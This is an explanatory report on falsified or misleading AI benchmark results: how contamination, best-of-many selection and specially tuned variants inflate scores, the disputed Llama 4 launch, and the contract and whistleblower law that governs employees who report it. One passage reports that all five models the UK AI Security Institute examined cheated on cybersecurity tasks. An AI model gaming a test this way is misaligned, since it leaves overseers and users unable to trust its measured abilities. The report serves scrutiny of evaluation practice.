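# Whistleblowing and resignation over falsified AI evaluation results: protections, channels and precedents

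## Evaluation misconduct: what it is and who can see it

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release and publish the results, usually in a table that compares the new model with its rivals. Most of the entries are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 software bugs to repair or 198 multiple-choice science questions. The questions used to score a model are called the test set, and they should not appear in its training data. Customers use the scores to choose products, and investors use them to judge which company is ahead.

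Evaluation misconduct means knowingly producing or publishing test results that mislead about a model's abilities or safety. An employee who discovers it may complain to a manager, write to a regulator, talk to a journalist or quit. Whistleblowing means that someone inside an organisation reports wrongdoing to a person or body that could act on it, so it includes internal and public complaints but not a silent resignation. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, and much whistleblowing does not qualify. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer does to an employee because of a report.

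### How a score is made

Testing starts with a test set and one version of a model. A company usually has many versions to choose from, because developers can vary the post-training (later training, after the first large pass over text, that shapes how a model answers). An engineer wraps each question in a prompt, chooses settings that control how much the answers vary between runs, collects the answers and applies the scoring rule. Tasks such as repairing code also need a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. Finally, someone decides which results go into the published table.

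Honest people make these choices differently. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, compares four code libraries that implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Each library words its prompts differently, and the default temperature, which controls randomness, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied prompts and temperatures on a single model, its average score moved between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. Scaffolds matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, changing only the scaffold shifted one model's score by up to 11% and another's by up to 15%.

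Technical failures can also affect scores. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use can make a server kill a test run that would otherwise have succeeded. Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can therefore differ by several points without anyone having cheated.

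### Where the process can be corrupted

The best-known form of corruption is contamination, the presence of test-set material in a model's training data, whether by accident or on purpose. It lets the model recall answers that it should have to work out. Suppose a model gets 60% of unseen questions right, but has seen a random quarter of a 200-question test and answers all of those correctly. It gets 50 answers right from memory and 90 of the other 150, so it scores 140 out of 200, or 70%. More generally, if a model has seen a share c of the questions and its true accuracy is p, its published score is c + (1 − c)p. The leak inflates the score by c(1 − p), so a weak model gains more from it than a strong one.

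Real leaks can be much bigger than a quarter. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have had only the first pass of training. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a benchmark question, and looked for other test questions that were not in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with the reference solutions. One of them still had the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%. The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE dropped from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points.

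That correction is harsh. It would lower the 70% model above to 45%, well below its true 60%, because the model would have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Leaks the researchers missed would have the opposite effect, leaving the corrected score too high. ERNIE's 16.6-point drop is better read as a sign of heavy exposure than as the exact size of the inflation.

A company can also inflate a score without touching the test questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose it has ten versions, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on 200 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the best score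 will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. The company should therefore expect to report about 65%, even though the version it reports is no better than the other nine.

Assuming that the versions' scores are independent overstates the expected gain, because all ten versions answer the same questions and, as Miller notes, models tend to agree on which questions are hard. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain falls from 5.3 points to about 3.8, which is still enough to change the rankings when models' scores are close.

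Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the weeks before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, they entered one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

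A company can also tune one version of a model to please a leaderboard's voters or graders and release a different version to customers. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena did not guarantee that the two matched.

After an evaluation is finished, a company can omit a benchmark on which its model did badly, or omit problems within a benchmark. For example, a score of 70% on 477 problems would fall to 66.8% on the full 500 if the model would have failed all 23 missing problems. If a note under the table discloses the omission, it is a limitation rather than a deception.

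Inventing a score is the crudest method and the easiest to catch once a model is public. Epoch AI reran GPQA-Diamond for the leading models of seven developers and used an outside evaluator's figure for an eighth company's claimed score. It found no significant difference from its own results in any of the eight cases. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. These results are decent evidence against invented GPQA scores, but they reveal little about contamination, because a rerun of the contaminated model in the first example would give 70% again.

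### Error, disputed practice and deception

A misleading score does not show that anybody meant to mislead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions reach training data. A web crawl can collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts that discuss the solutions. Post-training datasets can contain very similar questions. Someone can also add the test questions deliberately to raise the score. The resulting model may behave in much the same way in each case.

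Models can also produce false scores by themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had caught all five models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A company that publishes such a score without knowing the model cheated has made an error, but it commits misconduct if its staff know and still publish the score as a measure of skill.

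Some practices fall between error and deception, and people in the field disagree about them. One example is "benchmaxxing", which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines as optimising a model for a benchmark without training on its test questions, perhaps by writing similar problems or tuning to the answer format. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks in their original form and 68.0% after changes to the requirements or starting code. The drop probably comes partly from narrow preparation, though the changed tasks may also be harder. Such preparation can mislead a buyer, but the drop in score alone is not enough to call it fraud.

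Choosing the best of many tries is harder to classify, because whether it is misconduct depends largely on the rules. Chatbot Arena allowed at least some companies to do it under an unannounced policy. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, did not allow it and limited teams to two submissions a week. In June 2015 its organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months (ImageNet, 2015). They explained that this let the team pick the luckiest of several near-identical systems and use the test data to steer its research.

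The submission counts showed that the rule had been broken, but the evidence about who had ordered it came from inside Baidu. According to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*, the company's review found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed Ren Wu, the lead author of the paper that reported the results. Wu had earlier signed an apology for the "mistake". After the dismissal, Wu denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless" in an email quoted by AIwire (2015).

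Biomedical research has more experience of distinguishing honest error from misconduct. *Honest Error* (2025), guidance from the US health department's Office of Research Integrity, tells institutions to compare a claim of honest error with the raw records. They should ask whether the problem occurred once or forms a pattern, whether most of the errors favoured the hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct them.

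The question of which direction the errors run is also useful in AI testing. Crashed runs and cut-off answers normally lower a score, so a launch table in which every mistake favours the company's own model deserves suspicion. That pattern could also have an innocent cause, because engineers tend to look for bugs when a score is disappointingly low and may not look when it is high. A message that proposes adding test questions to the training data, or instructs a team to hide its weaker runs, is much stronger evidence of misconduct than any pattern in the scores.

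| Suspected practice | Records that would help settle it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test questions | Training-data lists that show what went in, when, and who added it | The company |
| Submitting a specially tuned version | Identifiers for the tested and the released model files | The company; the benchmark's operator may hold part |
| Publishing the best of many runs | Evaluation logs that include the discarded runs | The company; the operator, if the tests ran on its server |
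| Omitting bad results | Evaluation logs, and earlier drafts of the published table | The company |
| Inventing numbers | The log behind the number, or its absence | The company; a rerun can expose the falsehood |

### Why outsiders usually cannot tell

Training data is the largest gap. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had published the training data or usable overlap statistics for only nine of the 30 models it examined. Without the data, outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly. Disclosure has since declined overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades developers on 100 disclosure items, put the average score at 40, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque areas. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency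 in AI is on the decline*.

Outsiders have to rely on statistical detectors, which look for signs that a model was trained on the test questions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) worked out when such an audit can succeed. An audit has an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of false alarm, only if the share of seen questions is at least about 2.49 / (e√m), where m is the number of questions examined and e is the average shift in the detector's reading on a seen question, measured in standard deviations. In the first worked example the share is a quarter and m is 200, so e must reach about 0.7. A weaker detector would miss the ten-point inflation more than a fifth of the time.

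The formula is only a rough guide, since the sample sizes it prescribed failed in all nine of the authors' direct trials. Detectors also have a poor record in practice. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the access, not as evidence that the training data is clean.

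Occasionally a model's output reveals the leak. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and specifies no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. This is good evidence that grading material reached the model, but it does not identify who put it there or show that anyone at the company knew.

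Better publication rules would make some of the evidence public. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to have an audit trail that includes leakage checks, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaned-up set of questions. The audit trail would not include staff messages about what to publish, though employees may have seen those messages or may know which colleague to ask. But employees may also have seen only part of the evidence, since the people who assemble training data may not be the ones who write the launch table. An engineer who finds test questions in a data folder has found contamination, but still has to learn whether anyone trained on that folder and whether the people who published the score knew.

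### Safety tests and the federal definition of misconduct

All the examples so far concern capability evaluations, which test how well a model performs tasks. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause or assist serious harm. If it measures a dangerous skill, the company benefits from a low score, and a tester can reverse the same tricks by using a poor scaffold, allowing too few attempts, or publishing the worst of ten runs, which in the second worked example would average about 55% instead of 65%. Some AI statutes concentrate on severe harm, so an employee who reports a concealed safety result may have legal protection that a colleague who reports an inflated coding score lacks. The colleague may have to show that the score deceived investors or buyers.

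The US Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them, which would include reporting an invented benchmark score. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Hiding nine out of ten evaluation runs could meet this definition.

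A finding of misconduct also requires proof, on the balance of the evidence, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The last requirement would be awkward to apply in AI, because a company accused of publishing its best run could reply that its competitors do the same. However, the Office of Science and Technology Policy said it did not intend to approve a practice just because a community accepts it.

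Most launch tables fall outside the federal research misconduct policy, because it binds only federally funded research. The policy can cover an industrial laboratory's government-funded work, but not a company's private testing of its own product. The separate rule for health research covers only work with Public Health Service support and leaves whistleblowers and retaliation to other law, according to the August 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The National Science Foundation's definition, as reproduced by Northern Kentucky University in December 2025, mentions misconduct committed with AI tools, but only in research that the foundation funds or proposals submitted to it. A company that pays for its own tests can therefore publish an invented score without committing research misconduct in the federal sense, though it may break other laws.

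## The reported resignation over Llama 4

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, two language models that anyone could download and run. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the news site The Information had reported that Meta repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations.

Users soon complained that the models did worse than Meta's benchmark table suggested. About a day after the release, an anonymous author offered an explanation on 1Point3Acres, a Chinese-language forum for people in North America. The author claimed to be a researcher in GenAI, the Meta organisation that built Llama 4, and to have resigned over how the company was preparing the model for tests.

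### The anonymous post

Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives an English translation of the author's account. The author wrote that the internal model remained far behind the best open models despite repeated training. According to the account, company leaders then suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training so that the results would look acceptable across several measures. The author said they found this unacceptable, submitted their resignation, and asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report.

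A translation of the post soon reached r/LocalLlama, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and the story spread to X. VentureBeat called the post unverified and noted that many readers doubted it was genuine.

The translations differ in places. In Neowin's, the author is "also active in academia" and has only "heard" that Meta's vice-president of AI resigned for the same reason. In the one that the machine-learning blog FastML reprinted, the author is "currently in academia", which is odd for someone resigning from Meta, and states the vice-president's motive as fact. In both, leaders "suggested" using the test sets, and the author doesn't claim that anybody did so. The author could therefore be telling the truth even if colleagues later rejected the proposal and the published scores were unaffected.

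The claim about the vice-president is the easiest to check. The author did not name the vice-president, but FastML took the person to be Joelle Pineau, who held that post for AI research at Meta. Pineau had announced her departure on 1 April, four days before the release, and planned to leave at the end of May after eight years at the company, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure* quotes her farewell message on LinkedIn, in which she called the job "the professional experience of a lifetime".

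VentureBeat added that Pineau expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers and promoted Llama 4 over the launch weekend. It also reported that she worked in FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, rather than in GenAI. Departing executives tend to write kind farewells whatever their reasons, so her message by itself is weak evidence. Her promotion of the model is harder to explain if she had quit over falsified tests. No public evidence supports the motive the author attributed to her.

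The details that outsiders can check are consistent with a real insider, but a hoaxer could also have supplied them. Pineau's departure was already in the news, The Information had already described the model's troubles, and Meta had planned a developer conference, LlamaCon, for 29 April, which would have made an end-of-April deadline easy to guess.

### What Meta's staff denied

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice-president in charge of GenAI, responded on X within about two days of the release. He denied that Meta had trained on test sets, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the models' uneven quality on the services hosting them, which he expected to need several days to get their software working properly, according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Licheng Yu, a Meta researcher in computer vision and language processing, disputed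 the accusation under his own name in the comments on the post, according to BestHub.

Signed denials deserve some extra weight, because colleagues who know better can contradict a named person. But both men worked for Meta, and Al-Dahle was defending his own organisation's product. He did not address whether anyone had proposed using the test sets, which is all the author alleged. He also did not mention close copies of test questions, or test material that might have entered the training data by accident. Meta could have answered much of this by publishing the overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

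Technical faults did cause some of the early bad results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout's score on its combined index rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Maverick's score rose only from 49 to 50. The fault was in Artificial Analysis's scoring, not in the hosting services that Al-Dahle blamed.

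### The Maverick that nobody could download

Another complaint about the launch did not depend on an insider. Meta had advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena scores work like chess ratings. Ignoring ties, the standard formula implies that a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

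Researchers found in Meta's documentation that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". The version people could download was different. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, did not dispute this and told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants".

Two days after the release, LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, reproduced by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), LMArena announced policy changes, released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and promised to test the public version. The experimental version's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating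 Llama 4 Benchmark* reviews the contests and expresses bafflement that voters kept preferring answers that were wordy and often wrong.

On 12 April The Decoder found the public version in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gaps between neighbouring models were often tiny, so the rank is only a rough measure of the fall.

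LMArena also has a style control adjustment, which tries to remove the effect of features such as length and formatting. With it applied, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, so such features seem to explain only part of the difference between the two versions. The rest could come from a chattiness that the adjustment misses, or the experimental version may have given better answers to the kinds of questions people ask on the Arena.

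Opinions differed on how serious this was. The Verge found no explicit rule against what Meta had done. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had correctly labelled the model "Experimental" but had not said that the results did not apply to the free version. Nathan Lambert, whom VentureBeat describes as a former Meta researcher, called the advertised results "fake" but found the public model "quite smart".

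Meta disclosed the substitution, so the result was not forged. The episode looks most like misleading advertising, because the disclosure was accurate but easy to miss. Willison, who follows new models for a living, told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not having read the small print, and that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that received it. An ordinary customer would have been even less likely to notice the disclosure.

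### Twenty-seven private versions

At the end of April, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which gave evidence of how much private testing had come before the launch. They audited about 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that companies were testing under false names, they also collected 5,800 random contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity.

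All 27 of Meta's private models appeared in March. Over the three months, Google had ten, the startup Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Meta also had 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attributes the 27 only to "one provider".

Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so they used other methods to estimate the benefit of testing many versions. In a simulation, they gave a family of models an average score of 1,200 and tracked the best score as the number of versions grew. Their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

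Their experiment on the real leaderboard is more convincing. They entered the two identical models, whose scores came out 17 points apart, and two different late-stage versions of a larger Cohere model. The larger versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. A company that could publish only the better one would have gained nine places, though the two error ranges overlap slightly and some of the gap may be luck.

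Private testing also gives a company data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to testing three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained models on different mixtures of data and compared them on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style prompts. A model trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons, compared with 23.5% for a model trained on none. Meta's 27 versions could therefore have supplied training data as well as extra chances at a high score, but nobody has shown that Meta used them for training.

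LMArena, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It replied that its policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January. It objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human voters, and that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an equally good model instead of 50%. The gain then shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

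Arena is right that later votes will pull down a version that owes its rank to a lucky run of votes, but they will not remove an advantage that comes from picking the version whose style voters like best. Arena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought the first replies missed the main problem, which was that companies could pick a winner and leave the other scores unpublished. He wanted a footnote beside each top model listing how many versions the company had tried and what they scored.

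The argument from new votes has little bearing on Llama 4. More votes for the experimental Maverick would only have confirmed that people liked it, and would not have measured the version they could download. Arena also maintained that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it ranked the experimental Maverick second. Arena did promise that if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes.

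*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives a method for calculating how large a lead must be to remain statistically significant after 27 hidden attempts. With a single version, a lead is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.64 standard errors. The most cautious correction for 27 attempts divides the 5% by 27, which raises the threshold to about 2.90. That is too strict for versions of one model, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related versions count as between 5 and 19 independent ones, which puts the threshold between roughly 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. The exact figure depends on how closely the versions' scores move together, which only the company can measure.

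Yang and Chen also tested 394 leads between neighbouring models on a different site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 of them failed even the ordinary threshold for a single version. Small differences in rank can therefore mean very little, even when everyone behaves honestly. But Yang and Chen overstate the Llama 4 case when they write that Meta tested 27 versions and "released the best". Singh and colleagues never saw the scores, and the version that scored 1,417 was not the one Meta released.

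### LeCun's account

Yann LeCun, a much more senior figure, was the next to speak about the results. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, as Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports. In an interview published by the Financial Times at the beginning of January 2026, he said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

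LeCun probably did not witness the Llama 4 testing directly. In a late November post on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, he had written that he "has not been involved in any Llama", apart from a very indirect role in the first and a push to make the second openly available. He attributed Llama 2, 3 and 4 to GenAI. LeCun worked in FAIR, so he may have learned about the testing from colleagues.

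He also had grievances. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes his complaints that the product teams ignored FAIR's ideas, and his view that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. But Meta was planning to work with his new company, which gave him a reason not to invent damaging stories about Meta.

His remark about "different models" may have been referring to the experimental Maverick on Chatbot Arena, in which case he was confirming something Meta had already disclosed. The Decoder seems to read him this way, since it notes that the practice came to light almost immediately after the release. He may instead have been making a much more serious admission, that the team used several specially tuned versions to fill in the rest of the launch table, so that no single model could achieve all the scores under Maverick's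 name.

There is a little independent evidence on the second reading, but it covers only one line of the table. When Epoch AI reran GPQA-Diamond, the public Maverick did about as well as whichever version Meta had used.

LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and then "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun added that many people had left and that he expected more to follow. Meta did replace GenAI with a new group, TBD Lab, under Alexandr Wang, whom it hired in June 2025. The fudged results may not have been the only cause, since Llama 4 had also disappointed as a product. But if LeCun's account is accurate, Zuckerberg's reaction affected the whole organisation, including anyone in it who had objected.

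### How well the evidence supports each claim

The claim that Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets still rests on the anonymous post, whose author reported only a suggestion to do so. LeCun did not repeat the accusation. Some people took Maverick's poor results on tests outside Meta's launch table as support for it. In one user's trial, Maverick solved only 16% of the 225 coding tasks in the aider polyglot benchmark. When the fiction site Fiction.live tested models with questions about stories of 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), Maverick scored 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

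A model that had memorised the answers to popular benchmarks might well show this pattern, as might an honestly trained model that was bad at coding and long documents. Maverick was not weak everywhere. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time of the release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A fairer check would compare Maverick's scores on the original benchmarks with its scores on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Meta's training-data records could show whether the accusation is true, but the company has not published them. Neither the accusation nor the denials by Al-Dahle and Yu have yet been proven.

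There is far better evidence that Meta used different versions of Llama 4 for different tests. Meta's own documentation establishes this for Chatbot Arena, and LMArena's statement and the public version's much lower rank support it. The only evidence for the other benchmarks is LeCun's remark, which is second-hand and ambiguous.

No published account identifies the author of the post or confirms that anyone left GenAI for the reason given. The request to be left off the technical report might have offered a way to check, but Meta never published the report. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists authors, but it is a compilation of publicly reported details, so a name missing from it would prove nothing. A real employee would have had good reasons to stay anonymous, including the agreements that technology companies commonly ask their staff to sign, so the anonymity does not suggest a hoax. But because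 of it, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the best-known resignation over Llama 4 took place.

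## What AI employment and exit contracts forbid

People who join an AI company usually sign a confidentiality agreement and a share grant, and many sign further agreements when they leave. An employee who tells an outsider that a published score is false may breach several of these agreements, even if the employee is right.

| Term | What it forbids | When employees sign it | What a breach can cost |
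|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Disclosing almost any non-public information, such as evaluation logs or staff messages | On joining; the duty normally outlasts the job | Dismissal, damages, a court order to stop |
| Trade secrets | Disclosing secrets with commercial value, such as the make-up of training data | On joining, though the law imposes the duty even without a contract | Damages, up to tripled if the breach was wilful and malicious; occasionally prosecution |
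| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company, sometimes for life | Usually on leaving, in return for money | Damages, sometimes a fixed sum per breach |
| Arbitration | Taking a dispute to an open court | On joining or on leaving | A court halts the lawsuit and sends the dispute to a private arbitrator |
| Equity conditions | Whatever the company makes a condition of keeping or selling shares | In the share grant, and sometimes again in the exit papers | The shares, or the chance to sell them |

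A non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism that a confidentiality clause doesn't cover. Suppose a former employee downloads a public model, reruns a benchmark and announces that the company's score was too high. The result contains no secret, so a confidentiality clause doesn't prevent the announcement, but a non-disparagement clause can.

An arbitration clause keeps a dispute out of public court records, where colleagues with the same complaint might otherwise find it. The clause does not itself prohibit anyone from speaking, but an arbitrator can order a person to stop.

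Equity gives a company leverage over former employees. Shares vest after a set period of work, which means the employee has earned them. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, employees can often sell their shares only in tender offers, which are occasional rounds in which investors or the company itself buy shares. A company that decides who may take part can therefore punish a critic by excluding them from the sale, without cancelling any of their shares.

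### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His exit papers included a non-disparagement clause. He refused to sign them, expecting to lose vested equity worth nearly $2 million, most of his family's wealth.

On 17 May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in a report that Willison quotes. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed, which made its terms hard for outsiders to learn about. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

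In a severance agreement, a company normally pays a departing employee extra money in exchange for silence. OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned, which made its terms harsher than usual. The terms were also legally doubtful, because a contract generally requires each side to give something it did not already owe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised a day later. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, also acknowledged the provision in a message to employees leaked to Vox.

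Vox then published documents that made the claim of ignorance harder to accept. A termination letter signed by Kwon gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Altman had signed papers that gave the company broad powers over employees' equity, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took his signatures as a sign that he had known. Chief executives sometimes sign papers they have not read, so his signature is weaker evidence than Kwon's, which was on a letter that stated the threat plainly.

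Altman may well have been right that nobody had lost shares, but the threat could still pressure departing employees to sign, because they had no way to know that OpenAI would not carry it out.

Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. That promise covered Kokotajlo. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. A former employee released in this way could call OpenAI's testing dishonest, but ordinary confidentiality duties still barred them from publishing the logs.

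### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. Three of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it, as SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

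1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public as well as with these bodies, provided they protected trade secrets.
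4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth request goes furthest, because it would protect someone who gave confidential test results to a journalist. Its protection depends on what counts as a risk. William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI researchers who signed, defines a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. A concealed safety evaluation would easily meet this definition, but an inflated coding score might not, unless people were relying on the model for work where its mistakes could hurt someone.

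In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made no exception for reports of securities violations, and made staff give up the awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. If the allegations are accurate, the terms resembled ones for which the SEC had already fined other companies.

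### Which terms the law overrides

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule against such an agreement in 2015, when the engineering company KBR agreed to pay $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The wording alone was enough for the SEC to act, as it knew of no case in which the warning had stopped someone from contacting it.

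The rule binds everyone, including AI companies whose shares do not trade publicly. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that allowed former employees to contact agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC treated the loss of the award as an obstacle to reporting in itself, because awards are meant to persuade people to take the risk.

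Fines of this size would be small for a large AI company. The rule is also narrow, protecting only communication with the SEC about securities law. It covers a report about a false evaluation score if the company might have deceived investors with that score. The SEC enforces the rule, so an employee whose contract contains an unlawful clause receives no compensation under it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains a wider exception. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Contracts that govern employees' confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that mentions it. An employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees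 under the Act from an employee it did not notify in this way.

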